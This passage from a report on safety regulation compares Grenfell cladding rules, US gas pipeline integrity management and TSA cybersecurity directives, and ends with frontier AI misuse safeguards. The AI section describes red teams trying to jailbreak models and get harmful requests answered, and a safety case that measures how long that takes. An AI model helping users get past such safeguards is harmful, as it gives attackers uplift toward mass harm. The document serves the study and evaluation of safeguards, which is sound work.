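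But Class 0 worked as a fixed rule too, and it measured the wrong thing. Fixed rules also need a cut-off, so a block just under 18 metres can have combustible insulation that would be illegal on a slightly taller one. The ban keeps structural timber out of the external walls of tall blocks of flats, even if a designer could show that a particular building would be safe with it.

Judith Hackitt, an engineer who reviewed the building regulations for the government after the fire, wanted to keep outcome rules. In 2018 she recommended making named people responsible for proving that a building was safe, with a stronger regulator to check their work. Her report did not call for a ban on combustible cladding, but ministers went further than she advised.

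The inquiry also recommended a single construction regulator, which would take over product certification. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator each product's full testing history, and every certificate would include the supporting test results. Under these rules, Celotex would have had to disclose the failed test of February 2014, and the regulator could have asked what had changed by May. An AI developer that publishes only the red-team exercise that its safeguard withstood leaves out the same kind of information.

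Either approach could have stopped the Grenfell wall. The ban would have excluded both the panels and the foam, and a checker as sceptical as NHBC might have refused the foam. Where one known ingredient causes most of the danger, the ban is more dependable because it doesn't rely on finding a sceptical checker for every tower. The regulator still needs people who can judge whether fire barriers will work in a particular wall and whether residents should stay put, because a ban can't settle those questions.

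## Gas pipelines: safety plans judged by the inspector

England could ban the type of panel used on Grenfell Tower because officials knew which material was dangerous. Nobody has a comparable list of dangers for gas pipelines, where a disaster can start at one bad weld buried decades ago. The US government therefore requires each operator to look for the weak points in its own pipes, write a plan for dealing with them and follow it. An inspector then has to judge whether the plan is good enough.

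### Too few disasters to count

Transmission pipelines carry gas at high pressure over long distances, and the United States has about 300,000 miles of them. According to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), about two dozen companies own 80% of that mileage. Hundreds of other operators have the rest, roughly 70 miles each.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. Its *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015) puts the rate of "significant" incidents between 2004 and 2013 at 0.19 a year per 1,000 miles. An incident counts as significant if someone dies or needs hospital treatment, or if it costs at least $50,000 in 1984 dollars.

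At that rate, an operator with 70 miles of pipe would have one significant incident about every 75 years. It would have an 88% chance of getting through a decade without one, and an operator twice as dangerous would have a 77% chance. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence that a small operator is safe. Disasters are rarer still. Only two of the 20 years to 2013 had ten or more deaths nationwide.

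### The integrity management rules

The government adopted its "integrity management" rules for gas transmission lines in 2003. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) administers them, and most states inspect the pipelines that lie entirely within their borders. The rules cover wear, faults and accidents, while separate security directives cover hacking.

An operator first identifies its "high consequence areas", where a rupture could hurt many people. One permitted method draws a circle around each point on the pipe to show how far the heat from burning gas would reach. The radius in feet is

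r = 0.69 × d × √p

where d is the pipe's diameter in inches and p is its maximum allowed pressure in pounds per square inch. For a 30-inch pipe at 400 pounds per square inch, the radius is 0.69 × 30 × 20, or 414 feet. The rules apply if the circle contains enough occupied buildings, or a site such as a school or hospital. RSPA, PHMSA's predecessor, settled the definition of these areas in 2002, and gas industry associations petitioned it to reconsider.

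For each high consequence area, the operator considers nine kinds of threat, including corrosion, faulty manufacture, careless digging and landslides. It combines the likelihood of each failure with its consequences and ranks the stretches of pipe by risk. It then assesses the pipe, starting with the riskiest stretches, by a method that suits the threats it has identified. The main methods are:

| Method | How it works | Repairs per 1,000 miles assessed, 2010–2013 |
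|---|---|---|
| In-line inspection | A device called a "smart pig" travels through the pipe and scans the wall | 663 |
| Direct assessment | Staff work out where the pipe has probably corroded, then dig there and look | 264 |
| Pressure test | A crew fills the pipe, usually with water, at well above its normal pressure | 35 |

A pressure test breaks only pipe that is already close to failing, while a smart pig also finds smaller faults, so the last column does not rank the methods fairly. Direct assessment checks only for corrosion, and only where the operator chooses to dig, which is a more serious weakness.

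The operator must repair serious defects within set times and reassess the pipe at least every seven years. It must also take precautions against threats that assessments can't detect, such as mistakes by its staff. Operators had until December 2012 to finish the first round of assessments.

### Auditing a result and auditing a plan

Some federal pipeline rules require a result. For example, a coating must stick to the steel well enough to keep moisture out, whatever the coating is made of. A pipe that requires a pressure test must hold at the stated pressure.

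Integrity management is mostly a management-based rule, which puts it in the "macro-means" cell of the National Academies' grid. An operator's programme must have 16 elements, including record-keeping and quality assurance, but the rules set no maximum number of leaks or ruptures. They do contain some fixed requirements, such as the seven-year limit.

An inspector can audit a result by reading the chart from a pressure test to see whether the pipe held. Auditing a plan requires her to decide whether the operator had good reasons for choosing that test and for ruling out other threats. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to the transport secretary reports that state and federal officials found this difficult because they had no "one-size-fits-all" standard to measure an operator against.

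### San Bruno

On 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline burst in a residential area of San Bruno, California. The escaping gas caught fire, and the fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) is the official report on the accident.

The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), had relocated this stretch of the line in 1956 and installed a badly welded section with a visible flaw in its lengthwise seam. The flaw grew over the years, and the pipe broke when the pressure rose during electrical work at a terminal.

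PG&E's database described the pipe as seamless. An engineer who believed that record would have had no reason to worry about a seam weld, and PG&E did not identify faulty manufacture as a threat to this stretch. It did identify external corrosion as a threat, so in 2009 it used direct assessment, which cannot find a bad seam weld. PG&E did not dig at the place that later burst.

This plan might have been reasonable if the pipe had really been seamless, but PG&E had other evidence that something was wrong, and it left previously identified seam cracks out of its risk assessment. IBEW 1245's *Feds question transmission safety* (2011), a report by a trade union branch, quotes NTSB findings that a year after the explosion, PG&E's database still had "a large percentage of assumed, unknown or erroneous information" about the line.

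A pressure test would probably have exposed the weld, but pipelines built before 1970 were exempt from testing. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to PHMSA says the government added this exemption at the last stage of writing the rule, without public comment. Requiring the pipe to hold at a stated pressure would have worked even though the database record was wrong.

### How the plan passed its audits

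The California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, audited PG&E's plan in 2005 with PHMSA's help, and again in 2010. The NTSB found that the two audits had missed almost all the problems, although many should have been easy to detect.

PHMSA's audit guide had only one item about whether an operator's data were complete and accurate, and for that item inspectors mainly had to confirm that the operator had checked. The state's auditors did some spot checks of PG&E's database and verified that the company used cautious assumptions where it did not know a value. But the entry for the San Bruno pipe had a wrong value, not a missing one. The auditors might have caught the error by choosing a few stretches of pipe and asking PG&E how it knew what was in the ground.

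The 2005 audit found that PG&E had no process for deciding whether to install valves that close automatically or by remote control. PG&E responded in a 2006 memo that such valves would do little for safety because most of the damage from a rupture happens in the first 30 seconds. The memo did not directly discuss any of the seven factors that the rules required operators to consider. The state regulator apparently never evaluated the memo.

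After the pipe burst, PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas. One of its managers accepted that remote-controlled valves could have saved about an hour. The NTSB cites studies showing that most casualties and property damage come in the first few minutes, which gives the memo's main claim some support. But the long fire at San Bruno damaged more homes and kept firefighters out of the area. An inspector needed to know a lot about pipeline fires to see what the memo got right and what it left out.

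PHMSA was also supposed to check the state regulator. In the years before the explosion, it gave California's pipeline safety programme scores in the mid to high 90s.

Other operators made similar mistakes. In 2009 a pipeline burst near Palm City, Florida, on a stretch that the operator had left out of its programme, although the circle around it included part of a high school. The operator had sent a smart pig through the pipe anyway, but it was a type that can't accurately detect lengthwise cracks. An AI developer's safety plan can fail in the same way, because a developer that leaves a threat off its list will probably not run the test that would reveal it.

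### What the 2015 study found

NTSB's study covered the first ten years of the rules. It compared incidents in high consequence areas with those on the rest of the network from 2010 to 2013:

| | High consequence areas | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mileage | 7% | 93% |
| Incidents from corrosion or faulty pipe and welds | 5 | 95 |
| Incidents from other causes | 37 | 238 |
| All incidents per 1,000 miles a year | 0.53 | 0.30 |

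The NTSB concluded that the rules had kept failures from corrosion and faulty pipe or welds low, but found no evidence that incidents overall had declined in high consequence areas.

The favourable half of that conclusion rests on very few incidents. If pipe in high consequence areas had failed from these causes at the same rate as other pipe, it would have had about seven incidents instead of five. At that rate, chance alone would produce five or fewer about a third of the time. The comparison could also understate the benefit of the assessments, because operators assessed far more pipe than the rules required. A smart pig scans all the pipe between the stations where it enters and leaves, and only about 19,600 of the roughly 206,000 miles assessed in those years were in high consequence areas.

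The overall rate is higher near people partly because a rupture near homes is more likely to do enough damage to be reported. Equipment failures and digging accidents were also the most common causes there, and the assessment methods are poor at preventing either. But the rules require operators to reduce the risk from every threat, including these.

The longer trend is just as hard to interpret. Significant incidents rose from 0.13 a year per 1,000 miles in 1994–2003 to 0.19 in 2004–2013, but most of the rise came before the rules took effect, and the rate then levelled off. The rules may have stopped the rise, but other factors may have done so instead.

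NTSB was firmer about assessment methods, recommending that PHMSA stop operators from relying on direct assessment alone and require every gas transmission line to be accessible to in-line inspection. Operators used direct assessment for 17% of the mileage they assessed on pipelines within a single state, compared with 2% on interstate lines.

### What inspectors could judge

In 2014 there were 99 federal and 376 state pipeline inspectors. State inspectors spent about three days preparing for each integrity management inspection and eight days carrying it out. Most followed a 132-page federal guide, which one inspector described as "basically a paper audit". In a survey of state inspectors, 27% said they usually did these inspections alone.

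An operator's risk model can contain hundreds of factors, each with its own score and weight. Several inspectors told NTSB that they lacked the expertise or authority to challenge these models. Averaging can also hide a high-risk segment of pipe. One operator ranked its high consequence areas by their average risk, and each area had an average of 27 short segments. Suppose an area has 27 segments of equal length, of which 26 score 1 and one scores 100. Its average is 4.7, so it would rank below an area in which every segment scores 5.

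Inspectors did catch some poor reasoning. In 30% of the first round of federal inspections, they found that the operator had ruled out a threat without adequate justification. In 56%, they found that the operator had not properly considered how threats could combine, as when a digger dents a pipe that has already corroded. But state inspectors rated threat identification the hardest part of a plan to check, followed by risk assessment.

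The operators' own experts were not always well trained for the job either. Of seven operators NTSB looked at, only two required the person who validates their risk model to have any knowledge of mathematics or statistics. Hiring better inspectors is difficult because private companies pay more. The National Academies cite estimates that PHMSA's pipeline office was short about 25 employees a year on average between 2000 and 2016.

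After San Bruno, the NTSB recommended that auditors check an operator's results as well as its plan. Possible measures included incidents per mile, leak response time, and the number of wrong or missing database entries the operator had corrected. The count of corrections would have drawn attention to PG&E's records, but a low count can also mean that an operator never looked for errors.

### The argument for letting operators find the risks

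Regulators often use management-based rules for disasters with several interacting causes because, as the National Academies committee explains, the combination of causes differs from one site to another. A regulator can write a rule for each known fault and still miss the combination that leads to a disaster. Counting minor accidents doesn't solve the problem, because a firm can reduce everyday injuries without reducing the risk of an explosion.

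PHMSA also argues that operators can find risks a regulator can't see, because they know their own systems. The number of repairs supports this. NTSB's figures imply that operators made about 120,000 after in-line inspections between 2010 and 2013, and no regulator could have listed those defects in advance. But many of the defects might never have caused a failure, and operators might have found some of them without the rules.

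San Bruno is a counterexample, because PG&E did not know what kind of pipe it had. The argument is also weaker for small firms. When PHMSA extended integrity management to local gas networks, many small utilities said they had too few engineers to design a programme and would have preferred to be told what to do. PHMSA supported software in which a utility answers questions about its pipes and gets a ranking of the risks and suggestions for dealing with them. This makes compliance easier, but it moves much of the thinking from the operator to whoever wrote the software.

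Government reviews have not settled whether the rules work. The Department of Transportation commissioned an evaluation after San Bruno and released it in 2016. According to the National Academies, it found no clear evidence of the expected safety gains, particularly for gas transmission, and gave more credit to other rules, such as those on preventing digging damage. The National Academies committee did not assess the evaluation's statistics, which came with many caveats. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that PHMSA lacked measures of whether its amended rules for hazardous liquid pipelines had improved safety.

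### The rules since San Bruno

PHMSA has responded to accidents by making its requirements more specific, which some in the industry describe as a return to prescriptive rules. But Hall (2020) told a California Senate committee that PHMSA had still not finished a rule Congress had ordered almost ten years earlier, and that the proposed version would not have helped at San Bruno. In 2022 PHMSA required valves that can close quickly after a rupture, but only on new and replaced pipelines above a certain size. In May 2025 it asked for comments on how to make its repair requirements more cost-effective.

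A 2019 rule addresses the old exemption from pressure testing by requiring operators to confirm a safe maximum pressure for many older lines in populated areas, using a pressure test or another approved method. The rule as adopted gave them until July 2028 to do this for half the mileage and until July 2035, almost 25 years after the explosion, to finish.

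## Pipeline cybersecurity: outcomes against an attacker

Integrity management deals mostly with dangers such as corrosion and bad welds, which don't change in response to an operator's precautions. But a hacker can look for whatever the operator has left unprotected. The US government regulates pipeline cybersecurity separately, through the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

Until 2021, TSA had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines and did not track who followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers with ransomware, software that makes data and systems unusable until the victim pays. The company shut down its 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline to keep the attack from spreading. The shutdown lasted about six days, and panic buying caused shortages at many filling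 stations on the East Coast.

### Detailed orders

TSA issued its first directive within weeks. Operators had to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), appoint a coordinator reachable at any hour, and compare their defences with TSA's guidelines. GAO, the congressional audit office, pointed out that those guidelines left out key protective measures, so an operator could follow them and still have serious gaps.

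In July TSA (2021) announced a second directive, ordering operators to take specific measures against ransomware and other known threats. The two directives applied to about 100 operators, which carry 85% of the hazardous liquids and natural gas that move through American pipelines. TSA treated the second directive's text as sensitive. Dragos' *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Pipeline Security Directives* (2022), a paper from a company that sells industrial cybersecurity services, explains that operators could get copies but faced restrictions on showing them to contractors and vendors. Operators often need those firms' help to change their systems safely.

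Operators also objected to the content of the requirements, many of which suited information technology (IT), such as email and billing, better than operational technology (OT), the equipment that controls pumps and valves. For example, operators had 120 days to reset the passwords on all their OT equipment. Some of it could not support a reset, and on other equipment a reset could disrupt operations or create a safety problem. Operators normally save such changes for planned maintenance, which might not fall within the 120 days.

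TSA changed some of the deadlines in December 2021. In July 2022 it replaced most of the detailed orders with a version it called "performance-based – rather than prescriptive" (TSA, 2022).

### One requirement in two versions

A patch is a software update that fixes a flaw. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which had more than 800 entries by September 2022. The two versions of the directive treat patches very differently:

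| Type of patch | December 2021 version | Version since July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws in CISA's catalogue, on IT systems | Install within 15 days, or justify the delay and install within 30 days of the flaw's listing | Give every flaw in the catalogue priority |
| Other patches on IT systems | Install within 30 days | Follow the operator's own timeline, based on how critical the patch is |
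| Patches on OT systems | Test within 35 days, then install within another 35, or justify not installing | Follow the operator's own timeline, or describe other protections if patching would severely disrupt operations |

Under the older version, an inspector only has to check whether the operator met a fixed deadline. Under the newer one, she first has to know what timeline the operator chose and whether it makes sense for that equipment.

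DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), a notice from TSA's parent department, lists four outcomes that operators must achieve. The first is to separate their networks so that operational technology (OT) can keep running safely if attackers get into IT. This directly addresses the Colonial shutdown, since it lets an operator keep its pipeline running after an attack on its business computers. The other three are to prevent unauthorised access, detect threats through continuous monitoring, and patch in good time.

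None of the outcomes has a numerical limit, such as a maximum time for detecting an intruder. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) requires network controls "designed to prevent" disruption, so a successful attack would not by itself prove the operator broke the rule. The directive is closer to a management-based rule than to a performance-based standard on the National Academies' grid, although TSA calls it performance-based.

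Some experts wanted to keep some fixed requirements. Nextgov's *TSA's New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis* (2021) describes a hearing at which one witness praised a government scheme for electricity companies because it did not dictate the solution. But Kemba Walden, a Microsoft lawyer, said Congress should require well-established practices such as multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. The 2021 directive required multi-factor authentication. Since 2022, operators have been able to substitute other controls that reduce the risk by a comparable amount, and TSA staff have to judge whether the substitutes do so.

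### How the operator's plan becomes the rule

An operator starts by listing its "critical cyber systems", meaning any whose compromise could disrupt operations. TSA can tell the operator to add systems it left out.

The operator then writes a Cybersecurity Implementation Plan, which describes the measures it will use to achieve each outcome and when it will have them in place. In 2022 operators had 90 days to submit a plan, and they had to keep following the older measures until TSA approved it.

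Once TSA approves the plan, the operator must carry out everything in it. The directive states that the plan "sets the security measures and requirements against which TSA inspects". Suppose one operator commits in its plan to patching critical flaws in its control servers within 20 days, and another commits to 40 days because its equipment is harder to take offline. If both take 30 days, only the first has violated the directive.

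TSA (2026) says this gives the agency and the operator an agreed standard and removes "subjectivity from the process". It makes the inspector's job more objective, but the reviewer who approved the 40 days still had to decide whether that was soon enough. If reviewers accept a weak commitment, later inspections will only confirm that the operator is meeting it. TSA expects a manager to spend 8 hours and an analyst 24 hours on each plan review.

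An operator that permanently changes an approved measure must ask TSA to amend the plan no later than 50 days after the change takes effect. It must also request an amendment if it changes a measure because its own tests show that the measure doesn't work.

### The yearly checks

Each operator must also have a plan for testing its defences, and TSA must approve the plan every year. The tests must include penetration testing, in which the operator authorises people to try to break into its systems. The operator must assess at least a third of its measures each year and all of them within any three years, and report the results to TSA. Until 2024 the yearly minimum was 30%, which adds up to only 90% over three years, and operators asked TSA to clarify it.

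Every two years, the operator must also review the design of its networks, including records of the traffic on them. The 2021 directive had required a third party to conduct such a review every year. The operator must hold an annual exercise of its separate plan for responding to attacks, but TSA does not approve that plan.

Operators must report incidents to CISA within 24 hours of identifying them. The limit was originally 12 hours.

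TSA expects to inspect every operator once a year, with two inspectors spending 24 hours each. The inspectors can ask for firewall rules, network diagrams, activity logs and up to 24 hours of recorded network traffic, so they can compare the plan with what is happening on the network. The auditors at PG&E mostly failed to make that comparison for its pipes. But one day's traffic may contain no trace of an intruder who is inactive that day.

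### Why a quiet year proves little

A year without an incident can mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that an attacker got in and nobody noticed. In February 2024, US agencies warned that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon had broken into IT systems in transport, energy, water and communications. Sherman (2024), in *TSA Is Taking Steps to Enhance Cybersecurity, but Additional Actions Are Needed*, explains that the group was trying to position itself to cause disruption in a future crisis. An operator with these hackers in its network could record no incidents until they caused that disruption.

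Even if every attack were visible, a clean record would be weak evidence, as it is for pipeline ruptures. Suppose a weak operator has a 10% chance of a disruptive attack each year and a strong one has a 1% chance. Their chances of three clean years are 73% (0.9³) and 97% (0.99³). An inspector who at first thought an operator equally likely to be weak or strong should still see a 43% chance that it is weak after three clean years:

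0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.97) ≈ 0.43

This assumes that attackers behave the same way every year. Hackers who are waiting for a war before they attack do not, so the quiet years beforehand are almost no help in predicting what will happen when it starts.

If security is measured by counting reported incidents, an operator that improves its monitoring may look worse as its security gets better, because it will find and report more intrusions.

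### Why old tests lose value

A penetration test that finds no way in, like an AI red team's failed attempts, is evidence only about the people who tried. The 3/n rule therefore can't put an upper limit on the risk from other attackers. The test result also becomes weaker evidence with time.

An old challenge study can still apply to juice, but an unchanged firewall that kept attackers out in 2024 may fail in 2026 because someone has discovered a new flaw in it. Under the three-year cycle, an operator that tests a measure in January 2024 may not have to test it again until January 2027.

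Fixed rules can become outdated for the same reason. After the July 2021 directive, the law firm Freshfields warned that attackers adapt to defences and that some detailed requirements could become irrelevant. *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI urged organisations to replace quarterly updates with continuous patching based on risk. An approved plan can become outdated too. If it sets a timeline that was sensible in 2023, the operator can keep following it and pass inspections until someone changes the plan or the directive.

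Referring to CISA's catalogue partly solves the problem. When attackers start exploiting a new flaw, CISA adds it to the catalogue and operators must then prioritize it, so TSA doesn't have to rewrite the directive. But this only works for flaws that attackers are already known to have exploited.

### Why the plans are secret

TSA published the 2022 directive, but it keeps operators' plans and test results confidential. A plan must identify equipment whose passwords the operator won't reset and describe the protections that make up for this. That information would help an attacker choose a target.

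Secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding mistakes in the plans or comparing what TSA has accepted from different operators. The Grenfell inquiry wanted product certificates to include the supporting test results, which is reasonable for cladding, but similar disclosure about pipeline networks could help attackers find weak points. TSA and CISA can release anonymised findings about common weaknesses, but the public has to rely on government auditors to judge how well TSA checks individual operators.

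### What auditors and operators found

In September 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published an audit which, HSToday reports, found that TSA had not followed up on operators' assessments of their own defences because it had no standard procedures or formal system for tracking them. The audit covered the 2021 directives, which were detailed orders. TSA was failing to check whether operators had followed those too, so the audit is not evidence that detailed orders worked better.

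Sherman, a director at GAO, told Congress in November 2024 that TSA still had not acted on a 2022 recommendation to develop measures of how well its efforts were protecting OT and internet-connected devices. GAO had also found that the directives, which were prompted by a ransomware attack, did not match the federal government's recommended practices against ransomware. TSA can count approved plans, and by January 2026 all of the roughly 100 operators had one. But without better measures, it is difficult to tell whether their pipelines have become harder to disrupt.

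Staffing was a weakness from the start. In 2018 GAO found that TSA had not worked out how many people or what cybersecurity skills its pipeline security branch needed. TSA finished a workforce assessment in May 2021, the month of the Colonial attack, and found that it lacked qualified cybersecurity staff and had misclassified more than a third of its job descriptions. GAO then closed its recommendation, but the recommendation had asked only for a workforce plan, so the closure does not show that TSA hired the people it needed.

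Three pipeline companies in a TSA study said their first plans often needed several rounds of revision because they were unsure what TSA wanted and how much detail to give. TSA dealt with this by working with operators individually. The study also led TSA to raise its estimate of the time needed for the annual testing plan and report from 40 hours to 160. TSA now estimates that each operator spends about 800 hours and $75,000 a year on paperwork for the directive, not counting the security measures themselves.

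Dragos called the 2022 change a major improvement, mainly because operators could choose measures and dates that suited their equipment. It also found the definition of a critical cyber system somewhat vague, leaving some operators unsure which systems the directive covered.

### Temporary directives and an unfinished rule

TSA issued the directives under emergency powers that let it skip public comment, and it has kept renewing them. In Industrial Cyber's *TSA directives enhance oil and gas pipeline cybersecurity*, a TSA official said the directives are meant to be temporary and usually last a year. The latest version TSA listed in January 2026 took effect on 3 May 2025. According to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), that version still requires an implementation plan with the same main elements.

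That January a federal appeals court upheld TSA's power to impose similar emergency requirements on airports (Bloomberg Law, *TSA Defeats Spokane Airport Board's Cybersecurity Rule Challenge*, 2026). The ruling makes a challenge to TSA's general authority over cybersecurity less likely to succeed, though the case did not concern pipelines.

A permanent rule has taken much longer. MeriTalk reported in 2023 that TSA aimed to publish a final version by September 2024, but that November it published only a proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024). The rule would cover 115 pipeline systems as well as railways and bus companies, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. Operators would still write plans for TSA to approve, but any outside assessors they used would have to be independent.

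In March 2025 the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee asked TSA about its plans for the rule and wrote that it was essential to assess whether the framework was effective, according to *House Homeland Security Chairman Green requests information from TSA* (Livesay, 2025). TSA had not finalised the rule by June 2026, when the Congressional Research Service warned that the Trump administration's order to reduce regulatory burdens could delay it further or change its scope.

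## Frontier AI: measuring how well safeguards stop misuse

Attackers who want to misuse a frontier AI model use the same interface as ordinary users. Developers and governments want the model not to materially help any attacker cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon. Nobody can observe that outcome directly, because such attacks are so rare. If one did happen, investigators would still have to work out whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model.

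The key quantity to measure is uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gets from the model beyond what search engines, textbooks and other conventional tools provide. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that AI safety research should measure uplift in studies with human users, because current evaluations concentrate on benchmarks and red teams. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported one such result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. But someone with a feasible protocol would still have much to do before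 having a weapon, and it would be unethical to test whether participants could do it.

Testers can directly measure how long a skilled person takes to get a forbidden answer out of a model, but estimating harm from that time is difficult.

### What developers count as sufficient

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes Claude, covers AI models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the developer of such a model should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it.

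This reads like a performance-based standard, but it does not specify how large an increase counts as significant or how strong the argument has to be. Anthropic accepts that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments. It recommends the test for the whole industry. The company expects to meet it but "cannot make guarantees", because attackers keep adapting.

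Anthropic's plan for its own models is more concrete. The company promises filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which are AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. This is a benchmark, like Britain's careful and competent driver, though the policy does not specify how to measure robustness. The benchmark also stays fixed as models improve, even though a filter that lets through one dangerous answer in a thousand does more harm when the model gives better answers.

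OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers, including these two and Anthropic, against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. The developers' thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues want paired thresholds, so that if a model's capabilities reach a stated level, its safeguards must reach a stated level too. The scores reflect only what each company has put in writing, so a developer's actual safeguards could be better or worse than its score suggests. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

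### The UK AI Security Institute's five steps

In February 2025 the Institute published a procedure for developers to follow, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises.

First, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, which kinds of attacker it is considering, and what it assumes. For example, it might turn a usage policy that forbids cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.

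Second, it lists its safeguards. Some, such as trained refusals, stop a user from getting harmful output. Others keep dangerous people from using the system, and a third group keeps the other safeguards effective over time. The procedure does not cover protection against theft of the model.

Third, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work, using red teams, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. The Institute wants outsiders to collect some of this evidence or to assess it. Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessments, because new attack methods will appear after release. These two steps correspond to validation and verification.

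Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify a claim that the safeguards meet the requirement. The Institute recommends showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

The procedure would expose a developer that had never written down what it was trying to prevent, but it does not set the level of protection required. Taken literally, a requirement to "prevent" misuse allows none, just as the standard FDA rejected for juice would have allowed no *E. coli*. Every system the UK AI Security Institute had tested by the end of 2025 would fail that requirement. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published in May 2025, gives a worked answer to the question of which measurements of safeguards developers should use and what thresholds they could set on them.

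### A safety case built on hours of effort

That answer comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a collaboration between the Institute and outside researchers. They imagine a developer whose model, without safeguards, could give a novice real help in causing large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a threshold, T.

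Experts first write a set of requests that represents what a novice would need to ask at each stage. The team that builds the safeguards does not see the set, so it cannot tune the safeguards to pass. If the real requests are too dangerous to give to testers, the developer can use safer substitutes, much as a juice laboratory uses a harmless surrogate microbe. The developer then has to justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly on both kinds of request.

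A red team tries to get the requests answered. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent, and this curve is the basic measure of how well the safeguards work.

Clymer and colleagues try to make the test harder on the safeguards than real misuse would be. Testers can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs answers in a particular order. The developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, makes sure they hold no shares in the company, and drops those who do much worse than the rest.

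Account bans need to be tested separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time testing everything else. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team estimates how long the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that estimate to account for illegal methods that the testers can't try.

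Suppose testers take 100 hours on average to get ten requests answered, and would have lost two accounts in the process. If replacing each account takes ten hours, the adjusted time is 120 hours, or three 40-hour weeks.

### From hours to expected deaths

The developer then has to estimate whether three weeks is enough to put people off. The uplift model calculates the expected harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

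where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected harm from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries. Experts estimate a, D and f(t), and the developer calculates R with no AI, with an unguarded model and with a guarded one, changing only p(t). (The formula printed in the paper for the case without AI contains the curve for the unguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

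The red team's result determines p(t) for the guarded model. If a person makes Q useful requests a week with an unguarded model, r requests take r/Q weeks. Safeguards add E(r) weeks, the time needed to evade them for r requests. So

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In the invented example, an attacker who would make ten requests in a week without safeguards needs three extra weeks with them, so the same progress takes four times as long.

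The paper gives no baseline figures, so the ones below are also invented. They are based on an assumed 40 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths from each successful attempt.

| Time the person will spend | Share of attempts | Chance of success, no AI | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 70% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 25% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 48 weeks | 5% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
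| Average chance | | 0.075% | 1.14% | 0.15% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 30 | 456 | 60 |

Someone who spends 48 weeks working against the safeguards makes as much progress as someone who spends 12 weeks without them, so the column with safeguards repeats the column without them, one row lower. Someone who gives up after three weeks against the safeguards has made less progress than they would in one week without them, and the paper assumes that success takes at least two weeks.

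The unguarded model adds 426 expected deaths a year to the baseline of 30, and the guarded model adds 30. The safeguards therefore remove 93% of the uplift, which is slightly more than a 1-log reduction on the scale used for juice safety. If T is 50 additional deaths a year, the developer may release the model.

No one could check this answer by waiting to see whether an attack succeeds, because with these figures the chance of a decade without a successful attack is 74% if there is no AI model and still 55% if there is a guarded one.

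### Acting before the risk reaches T

A red team's results go out of date, like those of a penetration test on a pipeline network. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release and lets its red team search the internet for new jailbreaks or buy them. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on almost any request.

If the tests predict that the risk will pass T, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily and then tested it by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to reach T because attackers still needed time to use the model, so a one-month deadline was short enough.

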